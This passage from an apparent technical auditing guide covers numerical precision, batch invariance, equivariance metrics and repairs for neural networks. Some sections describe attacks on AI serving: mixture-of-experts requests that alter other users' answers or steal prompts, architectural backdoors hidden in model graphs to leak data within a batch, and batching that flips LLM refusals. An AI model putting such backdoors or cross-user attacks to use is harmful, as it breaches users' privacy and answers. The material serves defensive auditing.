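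Peltre and colleagues describe a simulation in which several of these effects combine. The program proposes a change in the size of the simulated box and, if the energy would rise by ΔE, accepts it with probability exp(−ΔE/kT), where kT is about 0.025 electronvolts at room temperature. The total energy includes a large constant for each atom, so small differences can be lost to rounding, as the 1 was beside 100,000,000. Near a total of one million electronvolts, neighbouring FP32 numbers are 0.0625 electronvolts apart, and an error of that size changes the acceptance probability by a factor of about 12. Peltre and colleagues warn that such simulations would explode if sums varied from run to run. Forces are less vulnerable because they depend only on how the energy changes as atoms move, so the constants drop out.

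The same precision can therefore be fine for one use of a model and unsuitable for another. In *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026) used coarser formats for most of their training, which ran up to three times as fast with a negligible effect on accuracy. They switched these formats off when they used the finished models, because the noise slowed convergence in calculations such as finding a material's most stable structure. Even in training, they kept certain long sums in FP32 when the rest ran in BF16.

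### Checks for rounding

The most informative check is to rerun the test in higher precision with the same weights. Going from FP32 to FP64 makes each rounding error about 500 million times smaller. If the equivariance error nearly disappears, rounding caused it, but if it barely changes, the auditor should look for a stride, a border or a mistake in the code. The same comparison applies to a certifier, which also computes with rounded numbers.

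Passing a test in FP64 doesn't show that the version users will run would also pass, so the next test should use the deployed hardware, libraries and settings. The auditor should record the precision of matrix multiplications and sums separately from the format of the stored numbers, since the two can differ without any visible sign. Running the same input many times on one machine shows how much the output varies between identical runs. Peltre and colleagues did this with a batch of simulated water boxes, which they ran more than 100 times.

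Test inputs should include the cases that rounding affects most. For a language model, these are exact strings near the end of the longest permitted text. For an invertible network, they include noise and unfamiliar images. Atomic models need rotations by arbitrary angles. Quarter turns about the coordinate axes only swap coordinates and change signs, so they map a grid of rounded values onto itself and can make a badly quantized model look perfect.

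The numerical tolerance should depend on how the model will be used. If rounding changes each of a classifier's scores by at most ε, the label cannot change when the top score leads the next by more than 2ε. The auditor can count how many realistic inputs have a smaller lead. For a single force prediction, it is reasonable to require an equivariance error well below the ordinary prediction error. A long simulation needs its own test at full length, with a limit on how far the total energy may drift. If a language model has to copy account numbers, the test should count how many it copies with every digit correct, instead of reporting an average error.

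## Check that requests processed together stay independent

Rounding can also make the answer to one user's request depend on other users' requests. A server runs the model on a whole batch of requests at once to make better use of the hardware. The equations of most models treat each request separately, so the other requests in the batch should not affect the answer.

Engineers call this property batch invariance. Under the strict definition in *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026), the output for a request must be identical to the last bit in every batch that contains it, regardless of the batch's size, the content of the other requests or the request's position in the batch.

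### Why the batch size changes the sums

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes a language model's varying answers to the same prompt mainly to changes in batch size. It rejects the popular explanation that the main cause is the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor's cores deliver their partial sums. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time, and the kernels (low-level programs that each carry out one operation on the processor) that produce a model's output rarely add numbers in order of arrival.

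In a large batch, each core computes complete sums for its own share of the requests. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. A single core adding them in that order gets 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. If two cores take two numbers each, they get 100 and 0.8, which add up to 101 after rounding. Each procedure gives the same result every time it runs, but users cannot see how busy the server is, so the answer seems to vary at random.

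Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. They still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, so the answers can diverge further.

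### Fixing the order of addition

The remedy is to add the numbers for each request in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three kinds of operation that involve long sums:

- Normalization, which rescales a token's values, keeps each sum on one core even if other cores are idle.
- Matrix multiplication uses one fixed configuration for all batch sizes. This cost about 20 percent of the speed of the standard library.
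- Attention over a long text is too slow on one core, so the kernel has to split it. An ordinary kernel decides how many pieces it needs and might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The new kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the new ones. A better attention kernel reduced the 55 seconds to 42. Thinking Machines Lab had put little effort into optimising the code.

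Later work tries to avoid some of this overhead. Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result anywhere in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. *CoRun* (2026) therefore proposes padding batches to a fixed size while the model generates text. In *LLM-42* (2026), the server generates tokens with ordinary kernels, recomputes them at a fixed size and discards any that differ.

### How far to trust the fix

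Developers of serving software adopted the idea quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a version for the SGLang server in the same month. The vLLM server also offers batch invariance as an optional setting, but its documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still labels the feature as beta and lists the supported models and hardware.

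Such lists matter because a kernel that passes on one processor can fail on another. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tested the first version of vLLM's code with five small models on two consumer graphics cards, sending 1,000 identical requests at a time. None of the models was batch invariant, and one gave 6 different answers to one prompt and 632 to another. The code's author had reported success with a different model, and Yang and colleagues criticise the project for accepting such reports after too little testing. Later, with the setting switched on, one of vLLM's own tests failed intermittently on one type of processor but passed on others. The engineer monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp*, treats this as a failure of batch invariance.

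Kernels written by AI agents add to the problem. Bao and colleagues examined 83 published AI-written kernels for which batch invariance is a meaningful requirement, and 19 violated it. One kernel used the batch size to calculate how many pieces to split a sum into. The usual tests miss such violations because they allow small differences from a reference output.

Bao and colleagues also compared two ways of finding violations, using a pool of 200 kernels. Searching the source code for places where batch size affects the order of addition found 83 percent of the confirmed violations. Running the kernels with different batches found only 55 percent, and the two methods together found 92 percent. A run that reveals no violation is weak evidence of independence, partly because different batch sizes can share an order of addition. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*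 (2026) reports that some changes in batch size left the outputs unchanged.

### Whether batching can change a refusal

A change of wording is harmless in most uses, but a model might refuse a harmful request when tested alone and comply when it runs in a batch. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports four studies of this possibility, all at temperature zero.

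The first study used three small models, with one to three billion parameters, and batch sizes from 1 to 32. Some prompts tested safety, for example with harmful requests, and others tested capability with questions about knowledge and reasoning. The capability prompts served as a control, because a general disturbance should affect both groups about equally. Automated scoring labels for the answers (such as "refused" or "complied") changed in 0.51 percent of safety cases and 0.14 percent of capability cases.

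A reviewer then read 63 of the candidate changes and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the others were scoring mistakes, such as treating a reworded refusal as a different decision. This lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16 percent. Kadadekar gives no separate corrected rates for safety and capability, so it is unclear how much of the original gap was real.

The second study extended the test to 15 models and found no general tendency for safety labels to change more than capability labels; they changed 0.94 times as often. The share of safety labels that changed varied widely between models, from zero to 2.39 percent, and the type of safety training did not predict which models were fragile. The best predictor was how often a model's text changed at all (a correlation of 0.909). Part of this correlation is automatic, since a label cannot change unless the text does. Scoring was again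 automated, so these rates may include many mistakes of the kind the reviewer found in the first study.

The third study varied the other requests in a batch of eight and found no overall effect on safety, but it could detect only differences of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected rate from the first study. Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1 percent of cases that the requests had shared a batch. Of the 31 answers that changed between safe and unsafe, 28 became unsafe, which is a reason to run a larger test.

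The last study tested the cause directly by rerunning 55 cases from the first study whose labels had changed, all on one type of processor. With vLLM's ordinary kernels, 22 of the 55 labels changed. With batch-invariant kernels, no labels or text changed. This is good evidence that the ordinary kernels caused those 22 changes, but 22 out of 55 is not a failure rate, because Kadadekar selected only cases that had changed before.

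The four studies cannot show how often refusals change in real traffic, in large models, in models split across several processors, or when the server samples tokens at random. The corrected rate also depends on one person's judgment. Kadadekar recommends running refusal tests with the batch settings and kernels that the service uses, and including capability prompts as a control.

### When requests compete for experts

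Batch-invariant kernels don't keep requests independent if the model's own equations link them, as happens in some mixture-of-experts models. These models replace part of a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. To spread the work evenly, designers may limit how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch.

*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) gives a small example. Two requests contain two tokens each, and all four tokens should go to the same expert, which accepts only two. If the router fills the places in batch order, the first request's tokens take both places and the second request's tokens skip the expert. Swapping the requests would reverse the outcome, even in exact arithmetic.

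Hayes and colleagues added such a limit to the open model Mixtral, then searched for and found neighbouring requests that changed its most likely answer to "1+1=" from 2 to 1. The attack failed on Mixtral's default version, which has no limit. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, point out that requests also affect each other when each expert selects its highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch.

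*Capacity-Aware Inference* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing models often drop no tokens when they answer users, but the busiest expert then delays all the others. The paper proposes restoring capacity limits, which on one model made the expert layers 30 percent faster and lowered performance by 0.9 percent. It recommends dropping the tokens with the lowest router scores, because shuffling the batch doesn't change which tokens those are. Whether a token is dropped then no longer depends on its position in the batch, but it still depends on the other requests. If an expert has one place left, a token with a score of 0.6 gets it when a rival from another request scores 0.5, but loses it when the rival scores 0.7.

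Other designs deliberately make a token's experts depend on the other tokens in its batch. In Qwen3, each token uses 8 of 128 experts, so a batch of 16 tokens would need about 82 different experts if the router spread the tokens evenly. Loading these experts from memory takes most of the time. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the top few experts for each token, then adds experts already loaded for other tokens in the batch. With batches of 16, this cut the time spent in the expert layers by 39 percent in one Qwen3 model and 15 percent in a larger one, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. *XShare* (2026) and *BASE* (2026) also select experts for the batch as a whole.

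To tell whether one user's answer depends on another's request, an auditor needs to know the routing rule and any capacity limit in the deployed service. An average accuracy score doesn't show this dependence, and neither do the weights, since requests to the same model can be independent on one server and affect each other on another.

### Graphs that mix users' data

Someone could also link requests on purpose. A model file often contains a graph, which lists the model's operations and how data moves between them. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed that a person who can edit this graph can make it pass data between users in the same batch. The addition is tiny and stays inactive in ordinary tests. Batch-invariant kernels don't prevent this, because they would run the added operations as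 written.

Küchler and colleagues also built a batch isolation checker, which analyses the graph before anyone deploys the model. It works in four steps:

1. Fix the size of every input, and identify which parts of the inputs and outputs belong to which user.
2. Give each user's input its own label. Weights and other constants get a neutral label.
3. Follow the labels through the graph. An operation on a single value keeps that value's label, an addition combines the labels of both inputs, and a matrix multiplication combines the labels of all the values it adds together. Operations that move data also move the labels.
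4. Inspect the outputs. If a user's output has another user's label, flag the model.

The checker only needs to store the lowest and highest labels that reach each value. A value that depends only on user 1 has the pair (1, 1), and one that depends only on user 2 has (2, 2). Adding the two values gives a result with the pair (1, 2), and the unequal numbers show that data from different users has mixed. Later operations can only lower the first number or raise the second, so they cannot hide the mixing.

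If a model passes, the checker has proved that, for that graph at the sizes checked, no user's output depends on another user's input, whatever the users type. The checker can also flag harmless models, such as one whose graph adds zero times another user's input, which never changes the result.

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. It proved 361 of them safe, found leaks in 269, and reached neither verdict on the other 1,050. An analysis could stop early, for example when the checker had no rule for an operation.

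All 269 leaks came from an operation that stores numbers in 8 bits and sets its scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. Suppose one user's values run from 0 to 1. The 256 levels are about 0.004 apart, and the program stores 0.25 as 0.251. If another user's request in the batch contains the value 100, the levels are 0.39 apart and the program stores 0.25 as 0.39. This dependence can arise unintentionally, and Küchler and colleagues consider it potentially difficult to exploit. Choosing a separate scale for each request would remove it.

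The proof leaves out several parts of a real service:

- It doesn't cover timing, so one user might still learn something from how long a response takes.
- It assumes that the compiler translates the graph correctly and that the server handles batches and stored data properly.
- It doesn't cover graphs in which the size of intermediate data depends on what users type.
- It applies only to the input sizes checked. Küchler and colleagues warn that a hidden addition could activate only at other sizes, so every deployed variant needs its own check.

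A certified model can still fail Kadadekar's test, because the checker analyses the graph's operations but not the order in which a kernel adds numbers.

### Telling the causes apart

An auditor who controls the batches can start to narrow down the cause of a difference by running one request at temperature zero with many batch sizes and comparing the model's numerical scores for each token. Yang and colleagues found that long answers and large batches were more likely to reveal differences.

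The next step is to keep the batch size and all text lengths fixed and replace only the content of the other requests. In a model without experts, ordinary kernels should usually still add numbers in the same order, so a difference in the output suggests that the model's graph mixes the requests. In a mixture-of-experts model, the new content may also change how many tokens reach each expert, which can change the rounding. Repeating the test with batch-invariant kernels helps distinguish rounding from mixing. If the difference remains and the kernels work properly on that hardware, the dependence is in the model's equations.

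The cause determines which safety claims are in doubt. If only the batch size affects the rounding, an answer might reveal how busy the server was, but not what other people wrote. That is a minor problem for a privacy claim but a more serious one for a claim that the model always refuses a certain request. If the content of other requests affects the answer, both claims need further investigation.

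## Measure the property on the trained model

Checking the layers, borders, arithmetic and batching shows where a guarantee can fail, but how badly it fails depends on the trained weights, so an auditor has to measure the trained model. Several measures are in use, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Counting changed answers

For an invariance claim, the simplest measure is consistency. Draw an input x and a transformation g at random and compare the answers:

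consistency = P(answer to g·x = answer to x)

Worst-case consistency requires the same answer for every transformation in the set G:

worst-case consistency = P(answer to g·x = answer to x for every g in G)

Suppose G contains 10,000 transformations and each picture has exactly one that changes its label. Consistency is then 99.99 percent and worst-case consistency is zero.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of failure in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-2B on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions.

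| Change to the picture | Trials per picture | Trials that changed the answer (%) | Pictures with at least one changed answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic shift | 8 | 6.2 | 16.8 |
| Change of scale | 1 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Rotation | 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 |
| Added text that states an answer | 3 | 19.2 | 23.9 |
| All changes tried, including crops | 24 | 7.9 | 37.6 |

The figure in the last column is twice as high for shifting as for scaling only because each picture was shifted eight times and rescaled once. Testing more shifts could only raise the 16.8 percent figure, so it is a lower bound on the share of pictures that fail under some shift. If failures were independent and equally likely for every picture, eight trials at a 6.2 percent failure rate would affect 40 percent of pictures. The measured share is much lower because the same pictures fail repeatedly.

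### Measuring the size of the error

Counting misses any change in a model's scores that doesn't alter the answer. For numerical outputs, a common choice is the relative equivariance error, averaged over inputs and transformations:

‖f(g·x) − g·f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

Without the denominator, the result depends on the size of the network's values. *REViT-v2* (Zaheer, Moon and Park, 2026) reports the average absolute difference for an image transformer designed to respect rotations. Just before the classifier, the error was 0.00218 for the version built for quarter turns and 0.0001 for the version that also covers 45-degree turns. The second version therefore appears about twenty times more equivariant, even though 45-degree turns, unlike quarter turns, do not map the pixel grid onto itself. Its output values may be smaller, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

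Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, express the error as a share of the model's ordinary error. They rotate the input by T, run the network and turn the output back, which gives T⁻¹f(Tx). An equivariant network gives the same result for every T. If μ(x) is the average over all rotations and y is the correct answer, the mean squared error splits exactly into two parts:

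E‖T⁻¹f(Tx) − y‖² = E‖μ(x) − y‖² + E‖T⁻¹f(Tx) − μ(x)‖²

The last term is the equivariance error. If the correct answer is 10 and the turned-back predictions are 11 and 13 equally often, their average is 12. The squared error of that average is 4 and the equivariance error is 1, so imperfect symmetry accounts for 20 percent of the loss.

In three molecular models without built-in rotation symmetry, this share fell to 2 percent or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, but it did not always stay that low. After a million training steps, a protein structure generator still had a share of about 6 percent at one stage of its generation process. A force model trained on only 500 or 5,000 examples became less equivariant as training continued.

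The symmetry error's share of the loss can also rise while the symmetry stays as good as before. In the main force experiment, it rose from 0.1 to 0.3 percent because the rest of the loss kept falling. Shen and colleagues found that five to ten rotations per molecule give a stable average, but a sample that small could easily miss one bad orientation.

### The Lie derivative

The Lie derivative is the rate at which equivariance starts to fail as a transformation grows from nothing. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, applied it to image networks. Let g_t shift a picture by a fraction t of its width. Shift the input, run the network, undo the shift on the output, and differentiate:

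ℒf(x) = d/dt [g_t⁻¹ · f(g_t·x)] at t = 0

A classifier's output doesn't need to be transformed back. If a shift of 0.001 picture widths lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.900 to 0.899, the rate of change is about −1 per picture width. Gruver and colleagues average ‖ℒf(x)‖² over many pictures, divide by the number of outputs, and call the result the local equivariance error.

Subpixel shifts reveal faults that whole-pixel shifts hide. A ReLU passes every whole-pixel test, but its clipping creates fine detail that moves incorrectly when the picture shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Similarly, a stride of two turns a wave of 3/8 cycles per pixel into a false wave of 1/8, which moves three pixels to the left when the picture moves one pixel to the right.

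The Lie derivative also obeys a chain rule, which lets an auditor assign the error to layers. For two layers,

ℒ(f₂∘f₁)(x) = (ℒf₂)(f₁(x)) + J₂ · ℒf₁(x)

where J₂ is the Jacobian of the second layer, the matrix that describes how small changes in its input change its output. In a deeper network, each layer contributes its own error multiplied by the Jacobian of everything after it. If an early layer has an error of 0.2 that later layers shrink tenfold, and the last layer adds 0.05, the last layer matters more (0.05 against 0.02). Contributions can partly cancel, so their sizes may add up to more than the total error.

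In convolutional networks, Gruver and colleagues traced much of the error to downsampling and nonlinear layers. In vision transformers, the largest source was the step that cuts the image into patches, and most of the rest was spread evenly over normalisation, attention and the other nonlinear layers.

The method cannot test mirror reflections or reorderings of tokens, because no series of tiny steps leads to them. A derivative of exactly zero on every input would rule out failures at larger shifts, but a small average derivative measured on some inputs does not.

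The measurement also depends on knowing how the output should transform. Schlesinger and colleagues compared four networks on sets of points in a plane. An exactly rotation-equivariant network had the highest local equivariance error (1.00), because the assumed output transformation was wrong for it. An untrained network had the lowest (0.25), because its output hardly responded to its input.

Their alternative checks whether the pattern of similarities among a layer's responses to different inputs stays the same after the inputs are transformed. It doesn't require assuming an output rule, and it ranked the exact network first and the untrained one last. But an unchanged pattern doesn't prove equivariance, and the measure is largely insensitive to aliasing. An auditor who knows the correct output rule should therefore use that rule to measure the error directly.

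### Convolutional networks and transformers compared

Gruver and colleagues surveyed 410 pretrained image classifiers. More accurate models tended to have a lower equivariance error for shifts. Among models of similar accuracy, convolutional networks were not significantly more equivariant than transformers, and some trained transformers were more equivariant than many convolutional networks. Adding a blur before downsampling made a ResNet-50 more equivariant, but larger models, more data and better training had a greater effect.

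This result is less surprising given that both designs contain layers that alias, so neither was exactly equivariant to begin with. Training can also teach a model to handle rotation fairly well. A transformer pretrained on ordinary pictures and then trained on rotated digits misclassified 1.14 percent of them, half the 2.28 percent that Cohen and Welling reached with built-in symmetry. The best equivariant design in the comparison still did better, at 0.68 percent.

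All types of model were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less equivariant on medical images unlike those they were trained on.

The survey's link between accuracy and stability does not carry over to newer systems. Wani and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three vision-language families. From Qwen3-VL-2B to the 4B version, accuracy rose from 61.7 to 65.4 percent, but the share of pictures with at least one changed answer also rose, from 37.6 to 47.6 percent. In Gemma 3, that share rose from 47.1 percent at 4 billion parameters to 67.1 percent at 12 billion. These tests used larger input changes than the survey did, including misleading text, so the results don't contradict each other. But a team that replaces a model with a larger one has to measure stability again.

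### Why testing an untrained network is not enough

In *GC-LIF*, Luu, Luu and Thang (October 2026) show how misleading it can be to test only an untrained network. They built spiking networks, in which each neuron keeps a running total of its input that leaks away over time. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and resets. One version respects turns of 90 degrees, and another covers turns of 45 degrees.

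| Dataset and smallest turn | Differing spike signals, untrained | Differing spike signals, trained | Same prediction, trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese characters, 90° | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 |
| Japanese characters, 45° | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.19 | 58 |
| CIFAR-10, 90° | 0 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 45° | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.17 | 71 |

The guarantee holds for quarter turns, except for rounding error. A few neurons are so close to their threshold that adding numbers in a different order changes whether they fire. Luu and colleagues suspect that training brings more neurons this close to their threshold.

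For 45-degree turns, the untrained networks looked almost perfect, but the trained ones clearly failed. Across the trained networks, including versions that also cover reflections, predictions agreed on 58 to 72 percent of transformed inputs. Those averages include quarter turns, so agreement at the 45-degree angles alone may be lower.

The untrained networks passed because their deepest layers hardly fired, and two outputs with no spikes always match. Dividing by the size of the output didn't help, because in two cases that size was zero. When Luu and colleagues tested a separate untrained stack of layers that did fire, the fault was visible. After three blocks, 18.9 percent of the spikes differed under the 45-degree version and none under quarter turns. Testing an untrained network is therefore informative only if the network is active. Zaheer and colleagues measured equivariance only at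 random weights, so their figures support a claim about the design but not about the trained models they released.

The choice of transformations also matters. A rotation-equivariant convolution must rotate its filter positions in the direction that matches how it relabels orientations. When Luu and colleagues reversed that direction, the error stayed at zero for half turns but became as large as the output for quarter turns. A half turn clockwise is the same as a half turn anticlockwise, so a test that used only half turns would miss the mistake.

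A test can also cover too few time steps to detect a failure. When the leak rate differed between orientations that should share it, the network was still exact at the first step because the running totals started at zero, leaving nothing to leak. The relative error was 0.08 at the second step and 0.22 at the tenth.

Rotating a picture by 45 degrees requires interpolation, which adds error. Luu and colleagues had to measure this error separately before they could attribute the rest to the layers under test. It was 0.006 to 0.008, far below the 0.16 they found for the layers.

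### Tests that need no correct answers

An equivariance test compares a model with itself, so it needs no labelled data. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, extended this idea in October 2026 to an audit of 64 atomic models. They used fourteen probes, each based on a relation that physics or mathematics requires exactly. The probes fall into four families:

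| Family | Example of a required relation |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | Rotating a cluster of atoms leaves its energy unchanged and turns the forces with it |
| Self-consistency | The force on an atom equals minus the slope of the energy as the atom moves |
| Thermal equilibrium | The temperature inferred from the forces equals the temperature inferred from the atoms' speeds |
| Smoothness | The energy has a single minimum as a bond stretches |

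Each probe measures the deviation d from the exact relation and converts it to a score of exp(−d/λ), where λ is a fixed tolerance. A deviation of zero scores 1, and a deviation of λ scores 0.37. The overall score is the geometric mean of the probe scores, so one very bad result can lower it sharply. PET-OAM-XL got 0.11 but would have scored 0.75 with an ordinary average. Overall scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.95, although all 64 models have small reported errors on standard tests.

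On the rotation probe, models with built-in symmetry scored above 0.98, and mostly 1.000. Models that had to learn the symmetry from data, such as the PET and ORB families, scored close to zero. These low scores may overstate the problem because the tolerances are only 0.001 electronvolts for energy and 0.001 electronvolts per ångström for force. Errors of 0.004 in each give a score of 0.0003, and ordinary force errors can be ten times as large. For a safety argument, the deviation in physical units is more useful than the score or the ranking.

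The mirror-symmetry probe detected models whose design respects rotations but not reflections. Hänseroth and Dreßler built a crystal in which mirror symmetry alone forces one component of the stress to be zero. Rotation symmetry already forces two other components to be zero, and these serve as controls because a general fault would disturb them too. DPA-4-Pro scored 0.994 for rotation and 0.035 for mirror symmetry, and the UMA models scored between 0.13 and 0.18 on the mirror probe. By the scoring formula, 0.035 corresponds to a discrepancy of only about 0.3 percent of the stress. But the false stress always acts in the same direction, so it can slowly skew the crystal in a long simulation.

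The audit also includes a case in which the model with the lowest force error was the one that failed in simulation. Hänseroth and Dreßler further trained one model on 572 examples of a single material, using three methods. The version in which all weights were free to change had the lowest force error on held-out data (0.055, against 0.060 and 0.151) but an overall score of 0.04, against 0.88 and 0.99. In a simulation of a related sulphur crystal, it heated to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps and broke down at step 140, while the other two completed all 10,000 steps. Its built-in symmetry survived retraining, as it should, so it still passed the rotation and mirror probes to machine precision, and those probes did not reveal the failure.

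Passing every probe doesn't make a model accurate. A simple textbook formula for the attraction and repulsion between atoms scored 0.99, though it describes most real materials poorly. The comparison between models is also flawed because 50 ran in FP32 and 14 in FP64, and rounding lowers scores on the strictest probes.

### Unchanged answers, changed internal values

Wani and colleagues also compared their vision-language models' internal vectors for an original and an altered picture, then divided the distance between them by the typical distance for unrelated pictures. For Qwen3-VL-2B, this ratio averaged 4 percent for shifts, 9 percent for rotations and 78 percent for added text that states an answer. The model kept its answer in 81 percent of the trials with such text, so changed answers alone are unlikely to explain the large distance.

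The 78 percent comes from vectors for freely written answers, so part of it reflects changes in wording. Vectors taken before the model wrote anything also moved, though less. Their cosine similarity to the originals, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.87 with added text and 0.99 with shifts.

This movement isn't necessarily a fault, because a model that can read should register text in a picture even if it rightly ignores what the text claims. The movement matters for image search, but for labels a better warning sign is the margin, the gap between the scores of the top two answers. The margin can shrink long before the chosen answer changes.

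### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a test of n independent trials finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 1,000 trials and no failures, the bound on the failure rate is 0.3 percent. Supporting a claimed failure rate of at most one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

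The trials must be independent draws from the population that the claim describes. Ten shifts of each of 100 pictures are not 1,000 independent trials, because a picture that fails under one shift is more likely to fail under others. If there are no failures, the safe upper bound on the failure rate is 3 percent, calculated from the 100 pictures. The bound does not apply to a different population, such as medical images when the test used holiday photographs.

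Random trials do not bound the worst case. If one transformation in 10,000 always fails, 1,000 random trials have only about a 10 percent chance of including it, but someone searching for it may find it quickly. When the set of transformations is finite, the auditor can try them all. In a network with a total stride of 32 and no other defect, cyclic shifts repeat their effect every 32 pixels, so 32 × 32 = 1,024 runs cover every whole-pixel cyclic shift of one picture. Testing 1,000 random pictures this way takes about a million runs. If none fails, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.3 percent of such pictures are vulnerable to any whole-pixel cyclic shift. Fractional shifts and arbitrary rotations form infinite sets, so the auditor also needs a proof that covers the cases between those tested.

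## Repair the property and weigh what the repair buys

If measurements show that a network lacks a property it was supposed to have, engineers can change its layers, run it on several versions of each input, or train it differently. Most of these repairs reduce how often transforming an input changes the network's answer, but only some restore a guarantee, and often for a narrower set of transformations than the one that matters in use.

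### Blurring before downsampling

Most network designers had stopped blurring before downsampling because max pooling worked better than averaging layers, which blur. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, showed that a network can combine blurring with max pooling by applying the blur inside the max-pooling layer, after it takes the maximum at every position and before it discards samples.

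Zhang's example is the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. Taking the larger of each pixel and its right-hand neighbour, with the ends joined, gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. Sampling the even positions gives 0, 1, 0, 1. After a shift of one pixel, the layer samples the odd positions instead, which gives 1, 1, 1, 1. If the layer blurs before sampling, replacing each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, the two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. Their totals now agree, but the individual values still differ, so blurring gives no exact guarantee if a ReLU follows, as with the blurred spike.

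An anti-aliased strided convolution computes the convolution at every position, applies the ReLU, blurs the result, and then discards samples. In ResNet-50, this raised consistency by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the width of the blur, and accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Doubling the number of layers raised consistency by only 0.6 points. To save computation, Zhang left out the blur at the first strided convolution in ResNet and two other designs, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a network described as anti-aliased has a blur at every stride.

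### Choosing the sampling grid from the picture

Adaptive polyphase sampling, the method that Chaman and Dokmanić used to make even untrained networks perfectly consistent, keeps the stride but lets the picture decide which samples survive. A layer with a stride of s in both directions works as follows:

1. Split the feature maps into s² candidates, one for each possible starting point of the sampling grid.
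2. For each candidate, add up the squares of all its values across all channels.
3. Keep the candidate with the largest total.

A cyclic shift moves pixels from one grid to another, so the layer gets the same candidates in a different order, some of them shifted, and selects the same one each time. In the eight-pixel example from the first section, the layer would keep the even positions when the 4 is at position 2 and the odd positions when it is at position 3, so the sum is 4 in both cases. Because the kept values are identical, not just similar as they are after a blur, a later ReLU can't make them differ.

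The guarantee is exact for whole-pixel cyclic shifts and holds for any weights, provided that the picture's width fits the stride and no two candidates tie for the largest total. Ties are rare. They affected 2 and 10 of 50,000 ImageNet pictures in two versions of a ResNet-18 that combined the method with blurring. Without blurring, the method raised that network's consistency from 80.4 to 100 percent and its accuracy from 64.9 to 67.1 percent.

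The advantage shrinks when the shifts aren't cyclic. On CIFAR-10, with zero padding and randomly placed crops, a ResNet-18 with polyphase sampling was 95.12 percent consistent, while one with the widest blur was 95.13 percent consistent. Using both gave 96.25 percent. Polyphase sampling also has no guarantee for fractional shifts, because moving a picture by half a pixel produces pixel values that were not in any of the original candidates.

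### Removing aliasing from the nonlinear layers

Camera movement usually shifts an image by a fractional number of pixels. In *Alias-Free Convnets*, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) built the AFC network that Shifman and Weiss later tested, and proved that its output also stays the same under fractional cyclic shifts. They define such a shift as moving the one smooth curve that passes through the pixel values and contains no frequencies above the sampling limit, then sampling it again.

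The difficulty is the nonlinear layers. A ReLU puts a sharp corner into the curve, and a sharp corner contains waves of unlimited frequency, so no finite grid can represent it. Polynomials are better behaved. Squaring a wave gives

cos²(2πfx) = ½ + ½ cos(2π · 2f · x)

which contains nothing above twice the original frequency. In general, a polynomial of degree d multiplies the highest frequency by at most d. The repaired layer resamples the signal on a grid (d + 1)/2 times as fine, applies the polynomial, filters out every wave above the original limit of half a cycle per pixel, and returns to the original grid.

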